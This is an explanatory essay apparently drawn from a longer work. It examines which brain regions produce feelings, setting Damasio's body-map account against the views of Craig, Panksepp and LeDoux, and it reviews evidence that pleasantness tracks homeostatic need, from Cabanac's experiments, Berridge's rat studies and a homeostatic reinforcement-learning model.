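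The upper rear part of the insula has a body map, with the leg furthest back, then the arm, then the mouth. Stimulating it caused pain, warmth or tingling, usually in a single body part. Nearly two thirds of the arm sensations were in the hand. Recordings from 37 patients in Italy showed the same order when researchers stimulated nerves of the leg, arm and face. Stimulating the area below this map more often caused sensations in several body parts.

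Sensations from the organs were vaguer and came from sites further forward in the insula. Patients described nausea, or "waves of energy" in the abdomen, chest or throat, and five felt anxious or nervous. The front tip produced almost no sensations. So the clearest map in the human insula is of the limbs and face. Parvizi and colleagues found a region for the organs, which matter most to Damasio's account, but no comparable layout within it. According to Wang and Chang, earlier imaging work suggests a rough one.

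The location of the organ region isn't settled either. *Me, Myself and My Insula*, a 2023 review, recounts that in the mid-twentieth century the surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Faulk produced gurgling, rolling and nausea by stimulating the lower rear part of the insula. Parvizi and colleagues found visceral sensations almost entirely in front of that area. Penfield had no brain scans to show exactly where his electrode was, which may explain some of the difference.

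### Regions that map and regions that act

Damasio and Carvalho reason that if feelings arise from maps of the body, the likely sources are regions with an orderly body map. In the brainstem these are the NTS, the parabrachial nucleus, the periaqueductal grey and the deep layers of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where maps for sight, hearing and touch are aligned. In the cortex they are the insula and the two main somatosensory areas.

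They exclude the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the basal ganglia and basal forebrain, which do not appear to have such maps. In their view, these regions contribute to feelings by changing the body. The amygdala helps trigger the racing heart and flight that come with fear. The nucleus accumbens affects how pleasant a taste is, which they classify as shaping a response rather than mapping a state. They apply the same reasoning to the dopamine-producing cells of the midbrain.

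The division is not clean, because the mapped regions also act on the body. The NTS slows the heart. Stimulating the insula can change heart rate and blood pressure and cause vomiting, according to *Uncovering Interoceptive Human Insular Lobe Function through Intraoperative Cortical Stimulation*, a 2024 review. Damasio and Carvalho themselves say that the anterior cingulate cortex has a mapped organisation but is better known for producing actions.

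A brain region may also represent the body well without containing a map of it. The amygdala receives fibres from the parabrachial nucleus, so it has access to information about the body even if its neurons are not arranged in the order of the body's parts. Similarly, people consciously smell things even though, as Ran and colleagues note, the olfactory cortex does not preserve the elaborate map found in the olfactory bulb, the stage before it. This does not show that the amygdala produces feelings, but the lack of a map is a weak reason for ruling it out.

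### Mapped but not necessarily felt

Ran and colleagues found their map in mice under deep anaesthesia. If those mice felt nothing, as seems likely, then a detailed and orderly map of the organs can exist without feeling. *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* (2023) reports that neurons in the parabrachial nucleus also responded under anaesthesia when a laser warmed a spot on the snouts of mice to 50°C, though less strongly than in awake mice. The neurons' resting activity was more than five times higher when the mice were awake.

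Damasio and Carvalho could accept both results, because they already expect wakefulness to be one of the conditions for feeling a map. But then conditions like wakefulness, not the map, separate a felt state from an unfelt one.

A brain-imaging study of awake people, *Cardiac and Gastric Interoceptive Awareness Have Distinct Neural Substrates* (2023), supports the same conclusion. Volunteers attended to their heartbeat or their stomach while nothing disturbed either organ. Activity in the rear of the insula did not rise above baseline, and the researchers suggested that this area represents changes in the body rather than awareness of it. The patients of Parvizi and colleagues did report vivid sensations when a current passed through the same area, so activity there can lead to experience. But the current also spreads to connected regions, and Parvizi and colleagues warn that the sensations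 may arise elsewhere.

A map also doesn't show whether a state is good or bad. Ran and colleagues inflated the stomach balloon to volumes between 150 and 900 microlitres; a normal mouse meal is about 300. Larger volumes activated more neurons, and more strongly. An awake mouse would probably find 300 microlitres comfortable and 900 painful, but the recordings show only a response that grows with volume, and no sign of where fullness becomes unpleasant.

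The parabrachial nucleus may separate good signals from bad ones. Wang and Chang describe neurons in its outer part that project to the amygdala and respond to lithium chloride, which makes animals ill. Other neurons, nearer the top and middle, respond to a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They add that researchers have studied this nucleus mostly for its role in aversion and know little about how it handles pleasant signals. If the division is real, neurons in this nucleus are sorted by what a signal means for the animal, and the map in the NTS, which is sorted by organ, would not by itself give a feeling its valence.

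## What are primordial feelings, and which parts of the brain do they need?

If an anaesthetised mouse can have an orderly map of its gut, a map alone can't account for feeling. Damasio thinks feeling begins in the upper brainstem with a basic experience of being alive, which he called primordial feeling in *Self Comes to Mind* (2010).

Suppose the walker has drunk, eaten and rested, nothing hurts, and there is no bear in sight. On Damasio's account, the walker still feels the presence of their own living body. Such primordial feelings last as long as a person is awake. In a passage that Lundh quotes, Damasio describes them as "wordless, unadorned, and connected to nothing but sheer existence".

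In his 2010 book, Damasio treats primordial feelings as the start of the self. A university course handout, *Self Comes to Mind Keyterms, Methods, & Questions* (Tougaw, 2013), reproduces his hypothesis that the brain builds a self in stages, beginning with the protoself, a collection of images of the more stable aspects of the body. The protoself generates primordial feelings spontaneously. A fuller self appears when the brain relates the protoself to an object, such as a bear, and a still fuller one when it brings in memories and plans. In 1999 Damasio had described the protoself as unconscious, so experience began only with an object, but by 2010 he thought the body alone was enough for experience.

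He has since widened the term. In 2021 he wrote that the simplest feelings are vague and hard to place, unlike "mature feelings", which present the heart, lungs or gut vividly. Yet Lundh's examples of primordial feelings in that year's book include hunger, thirst, pain, pleasure and tiredness, and hunger plainly concerns more than existence. Damasio and Damasio have since classed such feelings, along with the bare "feelings of existence", as homeostatic feelings.

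One of the two meanings is easier to test than the other. Thirst comes and goes, so researchers can compare a thirsty person with the same person after a drink. If the theory is right, the feeling of existence is present whenever a person is awake, so researchers cannot compare an awake person with and without it. Most of the evidence about where feelings arise therefore concerns pain, hunger and emotion, and the evidence about the feeling of existence comes mainly from people who have lost consciousness altogether.

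The Australian physiologist Derek Denton used a similar phrase, "primordial emotions", for thirst, hunger, pain, the need for air and the craving for particular minerals such as salt. Each combines a specific sensation with a compelling intention to act, and when severe it can take over the mind completely. In Damasio's vocabulary these are feelings of drives. They are occasional and urgent, whereas primordial feelings in the 2010 sense are constant and quiet. Denton also thought that consciousness began with such states, but he did not place them in the brainstem alone, proposing that they arose in evolution when old brainstem systems for reflexes and arousal began to work together with newer regions, including the insula.

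### Craig's case for the insula

A. D. Craig agreed with Damasio that feelings represent the body, but thought they arose in the cortex. Craig (2009), in *How do you feel--now?*, proposed that the front of the insula is the basis of all subjective feelings, and that researchers should consider it a possible basis of awareness in general. On his account, the rear of the insula represents the physical condition of the body. The middle represents it again, combined with other information, and so does the front, which holds the version the person feels.

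Craig's evidence came from brain imaging. In an early PET study, he and his colleagues applied cool temperatures to volunteers' skin. Activity at the rear of the insula followed the actual temperature. The volunteers' ratings of how cool it felt correlated with activity in the middle of the insula, and most strongly with activity at the front on the right side. Later studies of painful heat found a similar split between activity that followed the strength of the stimulus and activity that followed people's judgement of it. When volunteers felt empathy for a loved one receiving painful stimulation, the front of the insula responded and the rear did not.

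By 2009 almost every imaging study of emotion had found activity at the front of the insula. The emotions Craig lists include maternal love, anger, indignation, romantic love and a feeling of union with God. The same area is active when people estimate short intervals of time, recognise their own faces or pick out a target in a rapid series of pictures. Craig took this breadth as evidence that the area supports awareness of every kind. It could equally mean that the area supports something all these tasks require, such as attention or effort.

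Effort explains one of Craig's own examples better than heightened awareness does. Volunteers had to judge the shape of a figure shown for a fraction of a second. As the display time fell below 150 milliseconds, their accuracy dropped towards chance and activity at the front of the insula rose. The study's researchers attributed the activity to effort. Craig suggested that it reflected heightened awareness of the moment, but the volunteers were seeing less of the figure as the activity increased.

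Craig also thought that the front of the human insula has no equivalent in the monkey, so if feeling occurs only there, it is hard to see how monkeys could feel anything. In *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals*, a response to an article arguing that fish do not feel pain, Damasio and Damasio argue that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex, so a different cortex is no reason to deny that an animal feels.

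Imaging can show that a region is active during a feeling, but not whether the feeling depends on it. To find that out, researchers need to study people who have lost the region.

### Patients without insulae

In October 1975, a 48-year-old man known as patient B developed a high fever, confusion and seizures from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. He spent three days in a coma, then recovered quickly, and his condition was stable within a month. The infection had destroyed the insula on both sides, along with much of the temporal lobes, the anterior cingulate cortex and other areas.

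Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) report in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* that all aspects of feeling were intact in patient B, although on Craig's account he should have felt nothing. He felt pain, pleasure, itch, tickle, hunger, thirst and a full bladder, as well as happiness, sadness, irritation and compassion. Damasio and Carvalho add that feelings seemed to dominate his mind and that his main concern was his immediate comfort. His brain damage did remove other kinds of experience. He had almost no sense of smell and could reliably detect only acetone and highly concentrated alcohol.

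Damasio and his co-authors concluded that the brain first produces feelings below the cortex, then repeats them in the cortex, which relates them to imagination and decisions. Patient B's case shows that a person can feel without an insula. It is weaker evidence that feeling doesn't need the cortex, because the patient still had the two main somatosensory areas, which also contain maps of the body.

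In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) studied a second patient, Roger, more precisely. The same infection, at 28, had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and his whole amygdala. These regions are active in so many imaging studies of pain that some researchers had treated them as the source of its unpleasantness. Feinstein's team asked Roger to hold a hand in water at 0°C for as long as he could, four times on different days. In other trials the water was warm. A curtain hid the water, and nobody told him beforehand which it would be.

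Roger kept his hand in the warm water for the full three minutes each time. He pulled it out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain rating reached the top of the scale in three of the four cold trials, and in the fourth he stopped at 8.7 out of 10. An expert who did not know the water temperature also scored his facial expressions. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the missing regions may do more to regulate pain than to produce it. Roger clearly suffered, but this inference is less certain because he was 55 and the healthy men averaged 29 years old. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) had found in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* that his self-awareness had survived too.

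The best lesion evidence for Craig's view is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise a painful stimulus but are not distressed by it. Schilder and Stengel described a patient in 1928 who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but was indifferent to pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six people who developed asymbolia after strokes that damaged the insula on one side. The strokes often damaged neighbouring areas too, and Feinstein and colleagues note that nobody has replicated the finding.

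Roger's case is also hard to reconcile with the usual explanation for asymbolia. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula disconnects the somatosensory cortex from the amygdala, so the sensation no longer triggers an emotional response. Roger has no amygdala, but the cold water distressed him. Damage to the rear of the insula and the adjacent area can even cause severe, lasting pain. The cortex evidently influences how much pain bothers people, but this evidence does not show that it is the only place where pain can be felt.

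Damasio and Carvalho use other patients to argue that the somatosensory areas are unnecessary as well. Damage there has little effect on pain or the sense of temperature, and people and monkeys with large lesions on both sides still behave as if they feel. But these patients still had an insula, while Patient B had no insula but still had somatosensory cortex, so either region might support feeling when the other is missing. Nobody has described an adult who lost both regions entirely and could still report a feeling.

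### Children without most of the cortex

Children with hydranencephaly are born with almost no cerebral hemispheres, usually because a stroke or infection destroyed the tissue before birth. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem and often part of the thalamus survive. Doctors have tended to expect these children to remain in a vegetative state, awake but unaware.

The Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker disputed this in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He had read thousands of messages between parents in an online support group and spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children were often alert. They smiled and laughed, and they fussed, cried or arched their backs when something displeased them. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys and tunes. A photograph in the paper shows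 a three-year-old girl reacting with evident pleasure when her parents place her baby brother in her arms.

The children cannot say whether they feel anything. Parents may also read too much into a smile, and a brainstem can produce a smile or a cry as a reflex. Merker replies that the children's behaviour is too varied and too well suited to the situation to be a set of reflexes. For example, a child who laughs at one tune but not another is doing more than reacting to sound.

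Some cortex usually survives in hydranencephaly, and it might explain these children's feelings. Merker pointed out that the surviving pieces are often in the visual area, while the auditory cortex is usually gone, yet the children tend to hear better than they see. That makes the remnants an unlikely explanation. A harder problem for Damasio is that these brains developed without most of their cortex. Their brainstems may have taken on functions that an ordinary adult's brainstem never has, in which case the children show what a brainstem can do but not where the walker's thirst arises.

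### Coma and locked-in syndrome

The opposite case is a person with a healthy cortex and a damaged brainstem. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma* (2003), Damasio and Josef Parvizi, who later led the study of insula stimulation, examined brain scans of 47 people who had suffered a brainstem stroke. Nine had fallen into a coma. All nine had damage to the tegmentum, the part of the brainstem towards the back, and in seven the damage was on both sides. The damage was confined to the pons in four of the nine and extended from the upper pons into the midbrain in the other five. Of the 38 patients who had stayed conscious, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum, and nine had only a very small lesion on one side.

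A stroke towards the front of the brainstem may instead cut the fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the muscles, and leave the person locked in. Such people cannot speak or move their limbs, but most can communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. They are conscious and they feel. This contrast matters to Damasio because the regions he thinks produce feeling, including the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey, lie towards the back of the brainstem.

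The systems that keep the brain awake are also in the brainstem. In 1949 the physiologists Moruzzi and Magoun found that stimulating the core of the brainstem in sleeping or drowsy cats produced the electrical pattern of wakefulness in the cortex. Other researchers later linked damage there to coma. Neurons in this region send noradrenaline, serotonin and other chemicals to most of the brain. The area most often damaged in Parvizi and Damasio's coma patients contained several groups of these neurons, as well as the parabrachial nucleus.

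Losing feeling in a coma shows only that feeling needs a brain that is awake. People in a coma also lose sight and hearing, but that doesn't show that the brainstem produces sight. Even a precisely placed lesion might not separate feeling from wakefulness, because the parabrachial nucleus helps to maintain wakefulness. When Fuller and colleagues destroyed it and a small neighbouring area in rats in 2011, the animals fell into a state like coma.

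Damasio told Nautilus that every patient he and his colleagues had studied with a complete loss of consciousness had damage to the brainstem rather than the cortex. He said very large cortical lesions also impair consciousness, but not in the same way. The link to brainstem damage does not hold for the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Many enter it after a lack of oxygen damages the cortex and thalamus but spares much of the brainstem. Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman, lived in this state for ten years. Pathologists found the worst damage in her thalamus, while the arousal systems of her brainstem were relatively intact.

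If the upper brainstem is enough for feeling, Quinlan may have felt something for those ten years without showing it. This is possible, since some patients with her diagnosis who appeared unresponsive at the bedside have followed instructions inside a brain scanner. But Damasio's claim that the brainstem creates feeling, and the cortex only refines it, is harder to support if it relies on feelings that leave no outward sign. Coma shows that the brainstem is necessary for feeling, but his claim also requires that the brainstem can produce feeling by itself, and Quinlan's case counts somewhat against that.

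### Separating feeling from wakefulness

*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* rejects the distinction between arousal and feeling. It treats arousal from the brainstem as a form of feeling, and wakefulness as the presence of someone who feels. This removes the objection by definition, but it also implies that anyone who is truly awake feels something, which again makes the vegetative state hard to explain.

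Philippi and colleagues distinguish the brainstem nuclei proposed for primordial feelings from those of the arousal system. Anatomists can separate the two sets, but a useful test of the distinction would need a patient or animal that had lost one set and kept the other.

Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, think such cases exist. They propose that the minimal system for feeling has two parts. The arousal system keeps the brain awake and responsive, and the periaqueductal grey combines signals from the body with information about threats to give the waking state its valence, or how good or bad it feels. In their view, neither part is enough alone, and an animal with only the arousal system would be awake but feel nothing.

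In some experiments, lesions confined to the periaqueductal grey abolished emotional expression but left wakefulness unaffected. The animals had what one group of researchers called an "affective blank stare". Larger lesions on both sides removed nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several species of mammal, and there are a few similar human cases. The smaller lesions are better evidence than coma about which brain regions feelings need, because loss of wakefulness cannot explain their effects.

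However, the periaqueductal grey also coordinates the outward signs of fear, so an animal without it would probably stare blankly even if it still felt afraid. Conversely, Cannon's cats displayed rage, but this did not show that they felt angry. A more informative test would be whether an animal without the periaqueductal grey still avoids places where something bad happened to it, using movements that the lesion has not affected, though this would show only that the animal learns from harm.

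Because the brainstem matures long before the cortex, Sal-Sarria and colleagues also suggest that a primitive form of feeling may appear in the last three months of pregnancy. This timing follows from their theory and cannot count as support for it, since a fetus's movements are at least as hard to interpret as the behaviour of Merker's children.

### Feelings from the circuits for action

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who worked mainly with rats, agreed with Damasio that feelings arise below the cortex. But he held that the circuits that produce an instinctive action also produce the feeling that goes with it, so the brain does not first have to map the body's changes, a step Damasio's account requires.

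Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, list seven such systems, capitalised as technical terms: SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY, which feel good, and RAGE, FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF, which feel bad. These systems supply raw experience, which learning attaches to particular things and thought later elaborates. An animal can therefore be happy or afraid without being able to recognise that it is.

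Their main evidence is electrical stimulation. A current in certain parts of an animal's brainstem produces attack, flight or other emotional behaviour. If the animal can control the current, it learns to turn it off at some sites and on at others. Panksepp inferred that the current feels bad at the first sites and good at the second. A reflex alone would give the animal no reason to press a lever. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play with one another, which fits his view that PLAY begins below the cortex.

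Stimulation can affect people in the same way. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with an electrode implanted to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. When current passed through a point slightly too low, in a part of the midbrain called the substantia nigra, her face showed deep sadness within seconds. She began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. She had no history of depression, and the sadness lifted within 90 seconds after the current stopped.

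In *Looking for Spinoza*, Damasio stresses that this patient's expression came before the reported feeling, as his theory predicts. Panksepp's theory can explain the same order, since it takes longer to put a feeling into words than to frown. The stimulation site is slightly awkward for Damasio, because he and Carvalho place the substantia nigra among the regions without a map of the body. He can answer that the current triggered the emotion there and that other regions mapped its effects.

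The two theories differ more clearly over a brain that has lost its connections with the body. In Panksepp's theory, Sherrington's dog, with nearly all its sensory nerves cut, could have felt its anger in full. In Damasio's, its feeling should have been weaker, unless the as-if loop made up the difference. The loop makes it difficult to design an experiment that would contradict Damasio's theory but not Panksepp's. The theories also differ less over thirst or hunger, which Panksepp traced to the body's needs and did not include among his seven systems.

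### LeDoux's objection

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University known for tracing how the amygdala responds to threats, thinks that neither a body map nor an action circuit is enough for feeling. He sets out his position in a 2023 book, which Lundh (2026) reviews in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*. LeDoux distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Creature consciousness means being alive, awake and responsive, and every animal with a working nervous system has it. Mental state consciousness, the only kind that includes feelings, is the ability to experience the world and one's own relation to it.

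LeDoux describes much the same loops between the organs, brainstem, hypothalamus and forebrain as Damasio does, but without referring to hunger or thirst as experiences. In his view, the brain first represents the body unconsciously, then represents that representation in its systems for thought, and the person experiences some of what those systems contain. He considers the prefrontal cortex especially important because it combines information from the senses and memory. A threat can thus make someone's heart race and make them freeze before they feel fear, and sometimes without their feeling it at all.

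*An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference* presents a 2022 model that similarly treats emotions as unconscious states of arousal in the brainstem and other subcortical regions. It links the conscious representation of those states to the insula, which is closer to Craig's view than to LeDoux's. Patient B's case is a problem for any version of this model that treats the insula as indispensable. It is less of a problem for LeDoux's view, because Patient B kept much of his frontal cortex. So did Roger, whose attention and working memory were normal.

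LeDoux can interpret most of the other evidence in the same way. The children without a cortex and the rats that turned off the current were awake and responsive, which by his definitions shows only creature consciousness. The woman in Paris described her sadness, but she had an intact cortex with which to experience it. Damasio and Panksepp think that when an animal's behaviour and brainstem both resemble ours, the simplest assumption is that it feels. LeDoux thinks these similarities don't justify attributing feelings to the animal, because similar behaviour can occur in humans without them.

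Lundh objects that LeDoux's account leaves it unclear what nervous systems added to life, if they did not bring feelings. LeDoux's answer is that they brought much faster responses. His demand for stronger evidence is a reasonable rule for interpreting experiments on rats, but a weaker reason to think that rats feel nothing, since newborn babies cannot describe their feelings either, and their prefrontal cortex is far from mature.

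## Does pleasantness change with what the body needs?

Researchers can test Damasio's second claim, that the valence of a feeling tracks homeostasis, without knowing which part of the brain produces feelings. They keep a stimulus the same, change the body's internal state, and see whether the stimulus becomes more or less pleasant. The physiologist Michel Cabanac did this with sugar water and temperature around 1970. He called this change in pleasantness alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation".

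### Cabanac's experiments

Cabanac's best-known paper on the subject, "Physiological role of pleasure" (*Science*, 1971), describes an experiment in which fasting volunteers tasted the same sugar solution every few minutes and rated how pleasant or unpleasant it was. The solution stayed pleasant when they spat out each sample, but when they swallowed, their ratings fell until they found it unpleasant. Boredom with the taste can't explain why ratings fell only when they swallowed the sugar, because they tasted the solution just as often when they spat it out.

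Sugar in the gut makes food smell less pleasant. According to *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception*, a 2022 review, Cabanac had fasting volunteers smell orange syrup repeatedly for an hour, and they rated it pleasant throughout. After they drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings dropped steeply over the hour.

Cabanac warmed or cooled volunteers' whole bodies in a bath and had them put one hand into water at various temperatures. Volunteers who were too cold enjoyed warm water and disliked cold water, while those who were too hot had the opposite preferences. Cabanac (1991) later stressed that once their temperature returned to normal, all the stimuli felt almost neutral. He therefore thought strong pleasure occurs only while a stimulus is helping the body return to its normal temperature.

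Fever shows that whether warmth feels pleasant depends on the difference between the body's actual temperature and the one it is defending. A body at 37.5°C is slightly too warm if it is defending its usual 37°C, and a warm stimulus on the skin is then normally unpleasant. In a fever, the body may be defending 38°C instead. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* explains Cabanac's argument that the same 37.5°C is then too cold, so the warm stimulus is pleasant.

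Cabanac wondered whether the body defends its weight in the same way. Cabanac, Duclaux and Spector (1971), in *Sensory feedback in regulation of body weight*, called the supposed mechanism a "ponderostat". They found that long-term dieting prevented sweet tastes from becoming less pleasant after a drink of glucose syrup, as they usually do. This would be expected if the body had a ponderostat, since a dieter is still below the defended weight after one sweet drink.

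The 1991 paper examines how pleasure could settle conflicts between needs. Volunteers in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour, at one of five slopes from level to 24% and one of five room temperatures from 5 to 25°C. For each of the 25 combinations, they separately rated how pleasant the temperature and the exercise were, and the researchers added the two ratings. In other sessions, the researchers fixed the slope and let the volunteers choose the temperature, or the reverse. The volunteers chose a cold room for a steep climb and a mild one for level walking, and by the end of an hour they had settled close to the combinations with the best total ratings.

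Cabanac concluded that pleasure is a "common currency" that lets an animal compare needs as different as warmth and rest. The experiment supports the weaker claim that ratings of pleasure predict choices. It can't show that the pleasure caused the choices, because an earlier, unfelt comparison could have produced both the ratings and the choices.

Later work on temperature complicates the link between pleasantness and the body's internal state. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception*, a 2023 paper, describes evidence that warming or cooling part of the skin can be pleasant even when core temperature has not changed. The researchers also found that pleasure arose when a local discomfort suddenly ended. Warming cold skin may still serve homeostasis by helping to keep the core from cooling later, but the pleasure then does not depend on an existing disturbance of the core.

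### Measuring pleasure in rats

Someone who rates a cake as less pleasant after a large meal may only mean that they don't want any more of it. The psychologist Kent Berridge has also warned that introspection isn't a direct readout of emotion, because people partly infer their own feelings. He therefore measured rats' reactions to tastes in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety* (1991). A tube delivered half a millilitre of liquid into the rat's mouth over 30 seconds while a camera filmed its face in a mirror under the transparent floor. Sweet tastes make rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter tastes make them gape, shake their heads and rub their chins on the floor. An observer who did not know the rat's condition counted these reactions.

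Berridge tested 23 rats in five states: after normal feeding, after 24 hours without food, after 48 hours without food, after an hour of eating as much cereal mash as they wanted, and after receiving 10 millilitres of diluted condensed milk through a tube into the stomach. Both the mash and the milk reduced the rats' positive reactions to every sweet taste. Because the milk bypassed the mouth, its effect could not have come from the rats tiring of a flavour.

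Hunger had a weaker effect. After 48 hours without food, the rats reacted more positively to a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. Their reactions to plain sugar did not become more positive, perhaps because those reactions were already as positive as they could be. Berridge found no reliable increase above normal in positive reactions to any taste after 24 hours without food.

Fullness also left the rats' negative reactions unchanged, even to the bitter mixture. They enjoyed the food less but did not start to dislike it. Cabanac's volunteers, by contrast, said that the sugar became unpleasant. Berridge suggested that the brain may produce pleasure and aversion separately and merge them before people become aware of them. If so, people could not tell a loss of pleasure from a gain in displeasure. The psychologist David Booth reads the evidence on rats differently. He argues in *Taste reactivity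 in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* that full rats are fussier about an unpleasant taste than starved ones, and warns against generalising from such tests without considering where a rat is in its normal pattern of meals.

### Salt

Laboratory rats eat more than enough salt and find very salty water disgusting. In *Sodium depletion enhances salt palatability in rats* (1984), Berridge and three colleagues showed that rats that have lost sodium react to strong salt solution with more signs of pleasure and fewer of disgust. Hunger made even plain water somewhat more pleasant, but sodium loss improves only the taste of salt. This fits Damasio's theory better, since the pleasure depends on which substance the body lacks.

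Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether the change requires learning. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, in its mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The researchers then injected them with drugs that produce the signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in.

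The next day, the salt lever appeared without the salt solution. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When the researchers later gave them the solution, the rats showed signs of pleasure 40 times as often as before, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. Once the rats had had normal sodium levels for several days, the lever attracted them much less.

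The rats' bodily state had therefore changed the value of a cue immediately, without their having to learn that salt now tasted good. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that bodily state affects learned cues much as it affects food itself. The walker's delight at the sight of a stream would be an everyday example.

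Robinson and Berridge also counted active neurons in other rats, using the protein Fos as a marker. The count rose most in part of the nucleus accumbens, to many times the normal level, when salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever. Depletion without the lever had a smaller effect. This suggests that the value of a stimulus can change in the nucleus accumbens, which, according to Damasio and Carvalho, is one of the regions that affect feelings without mapping the body.

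Pressing a bar for salt is harder to dismiss as a reflex than a rat's tongue movement. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on landmark experiments in eating and drinking, recounts George Wolf's finding that sodium-depleted rats pressed a bar at high rates for tiny amounts of sodium, and pressed more the more depleted they were. They did so within ten minutes, long before they could have made up the shortage. Wolf had shown a motivated action, though LeDoux would not take that as evidence of feeling.

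### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical version of the idea. They treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as blood sugar, temperature or osmolality. The set points together make up another point. They define drive, D, as the distance between the two. (For Damasio a drive is a set of bodily actions, whereas here it is a number.) The reward from eating, drinking or anything else is the amount by which it reduces D:

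D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's current state, hᵢ is the current value of one variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and K is what the meal or drink adds. The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive D rises as the body moves away from its set points. If food is the only need, with n = 4 and m = 2, D is the square of the deficit.

Suppose an animal eats two units of food. If it was 10 units short, it is now 8 short, so D falls from 100 to 64 and the reward is 36. If it was only 4 short, D falls from 16 to 4 and the reward is 12. If it needed nothing, it is now 2 units over, so D rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4. In that last case the food acts as a punishment, as swallowed sugar eventually did for Cabanac's volunteers.

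Without the square, D would just be the deficit, and two units would be worth 2 to both the very hungry and the slightly hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n to be greater than m, so that each further unit of deficit adds more to D than the one before.

In the formula, one need also reduces the value of satisfying another. If the animal that is 10 units short of food is also 10 units short of water, D is about 141 before it eats and 119 afterwards, so the same two units of food are worth about 23 instead of 36. A thirsty walker may therefore have little interest in a sandwich. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

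They then prove that an animal that maximizes its reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it values a reward less the longer it has to wait. Without this discounting, the proof fails. An animal that lets its deficit grow from 4 to 10 loses 84 points of reward, but it gets all 84 back if it later returns to 4, so it has no reason to keep the deficit from growing. With discounting, the earlier loss outweighs the later gain. If pleasure worked like this reward, pursuing it would keep an animal alive even if the animal knew nothing about physiology.

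In the simplest form of the model, reward is the fall in drive. The psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held roughly the same view. One problem for Hull was that food injected into a vein reduces the deficit but is not rewarding. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount to the stomach. Yet how soon the animals were sated depended only on the total amount of water they received.

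Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce drive, and treats this estimate as the reward. The estimate can be wrong, and they suggest that saccharin tastes rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain expect energy that saccharin doesn't provide. This resolves Hull's problem but weakens the connection between reward and the body. If pleasure follows such an estimate, it reflects what the brain expects a food to do for the body, even if the body's state doesn't change.

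People eat very palatable food, such as chocolate, even when they don't need it, so Keramati and Gutkin also add a constant, T, to their model's reward for such food. If T is 10, the two units that were worth −4 to a full animal are worth 6, and it keeps eating past its set point. The constant fits what people do, but it adds a reward that doesn't depend on need.

The model also assumes set points. If it used a range like Cannon's instead, two surplus units would carry no penalty as long as the animal stayed within that range. The model implies that eating past the set point is punishing, but Berridge's full rats did not react with more disgust. Perhaps the model's negative reward corresponds to refusing food rather than finding it disgusting.

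Salt is the clearest demonstration in eating of alliesthesia, the change in a stimulus's pleasantness with the body's state. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), researchers recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrain of rats. A salty solution reduced the neurons' activity below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium, but produced larger peaks than sugar did when the rats were short of it. The researchers knew of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state, so salt may not be a typical example.

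### When pleasure and need come apart

People often feel too full for another mouthful of the main course but still want dessert. In experiments by Barbara and Edmund Rolls and their colleagues, eating a food reduced its pleasantness more than that of other foods, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. The body's energy level is the same whichever food someone tastes next, so it can't explain why one food has lost more of its appeal than another.

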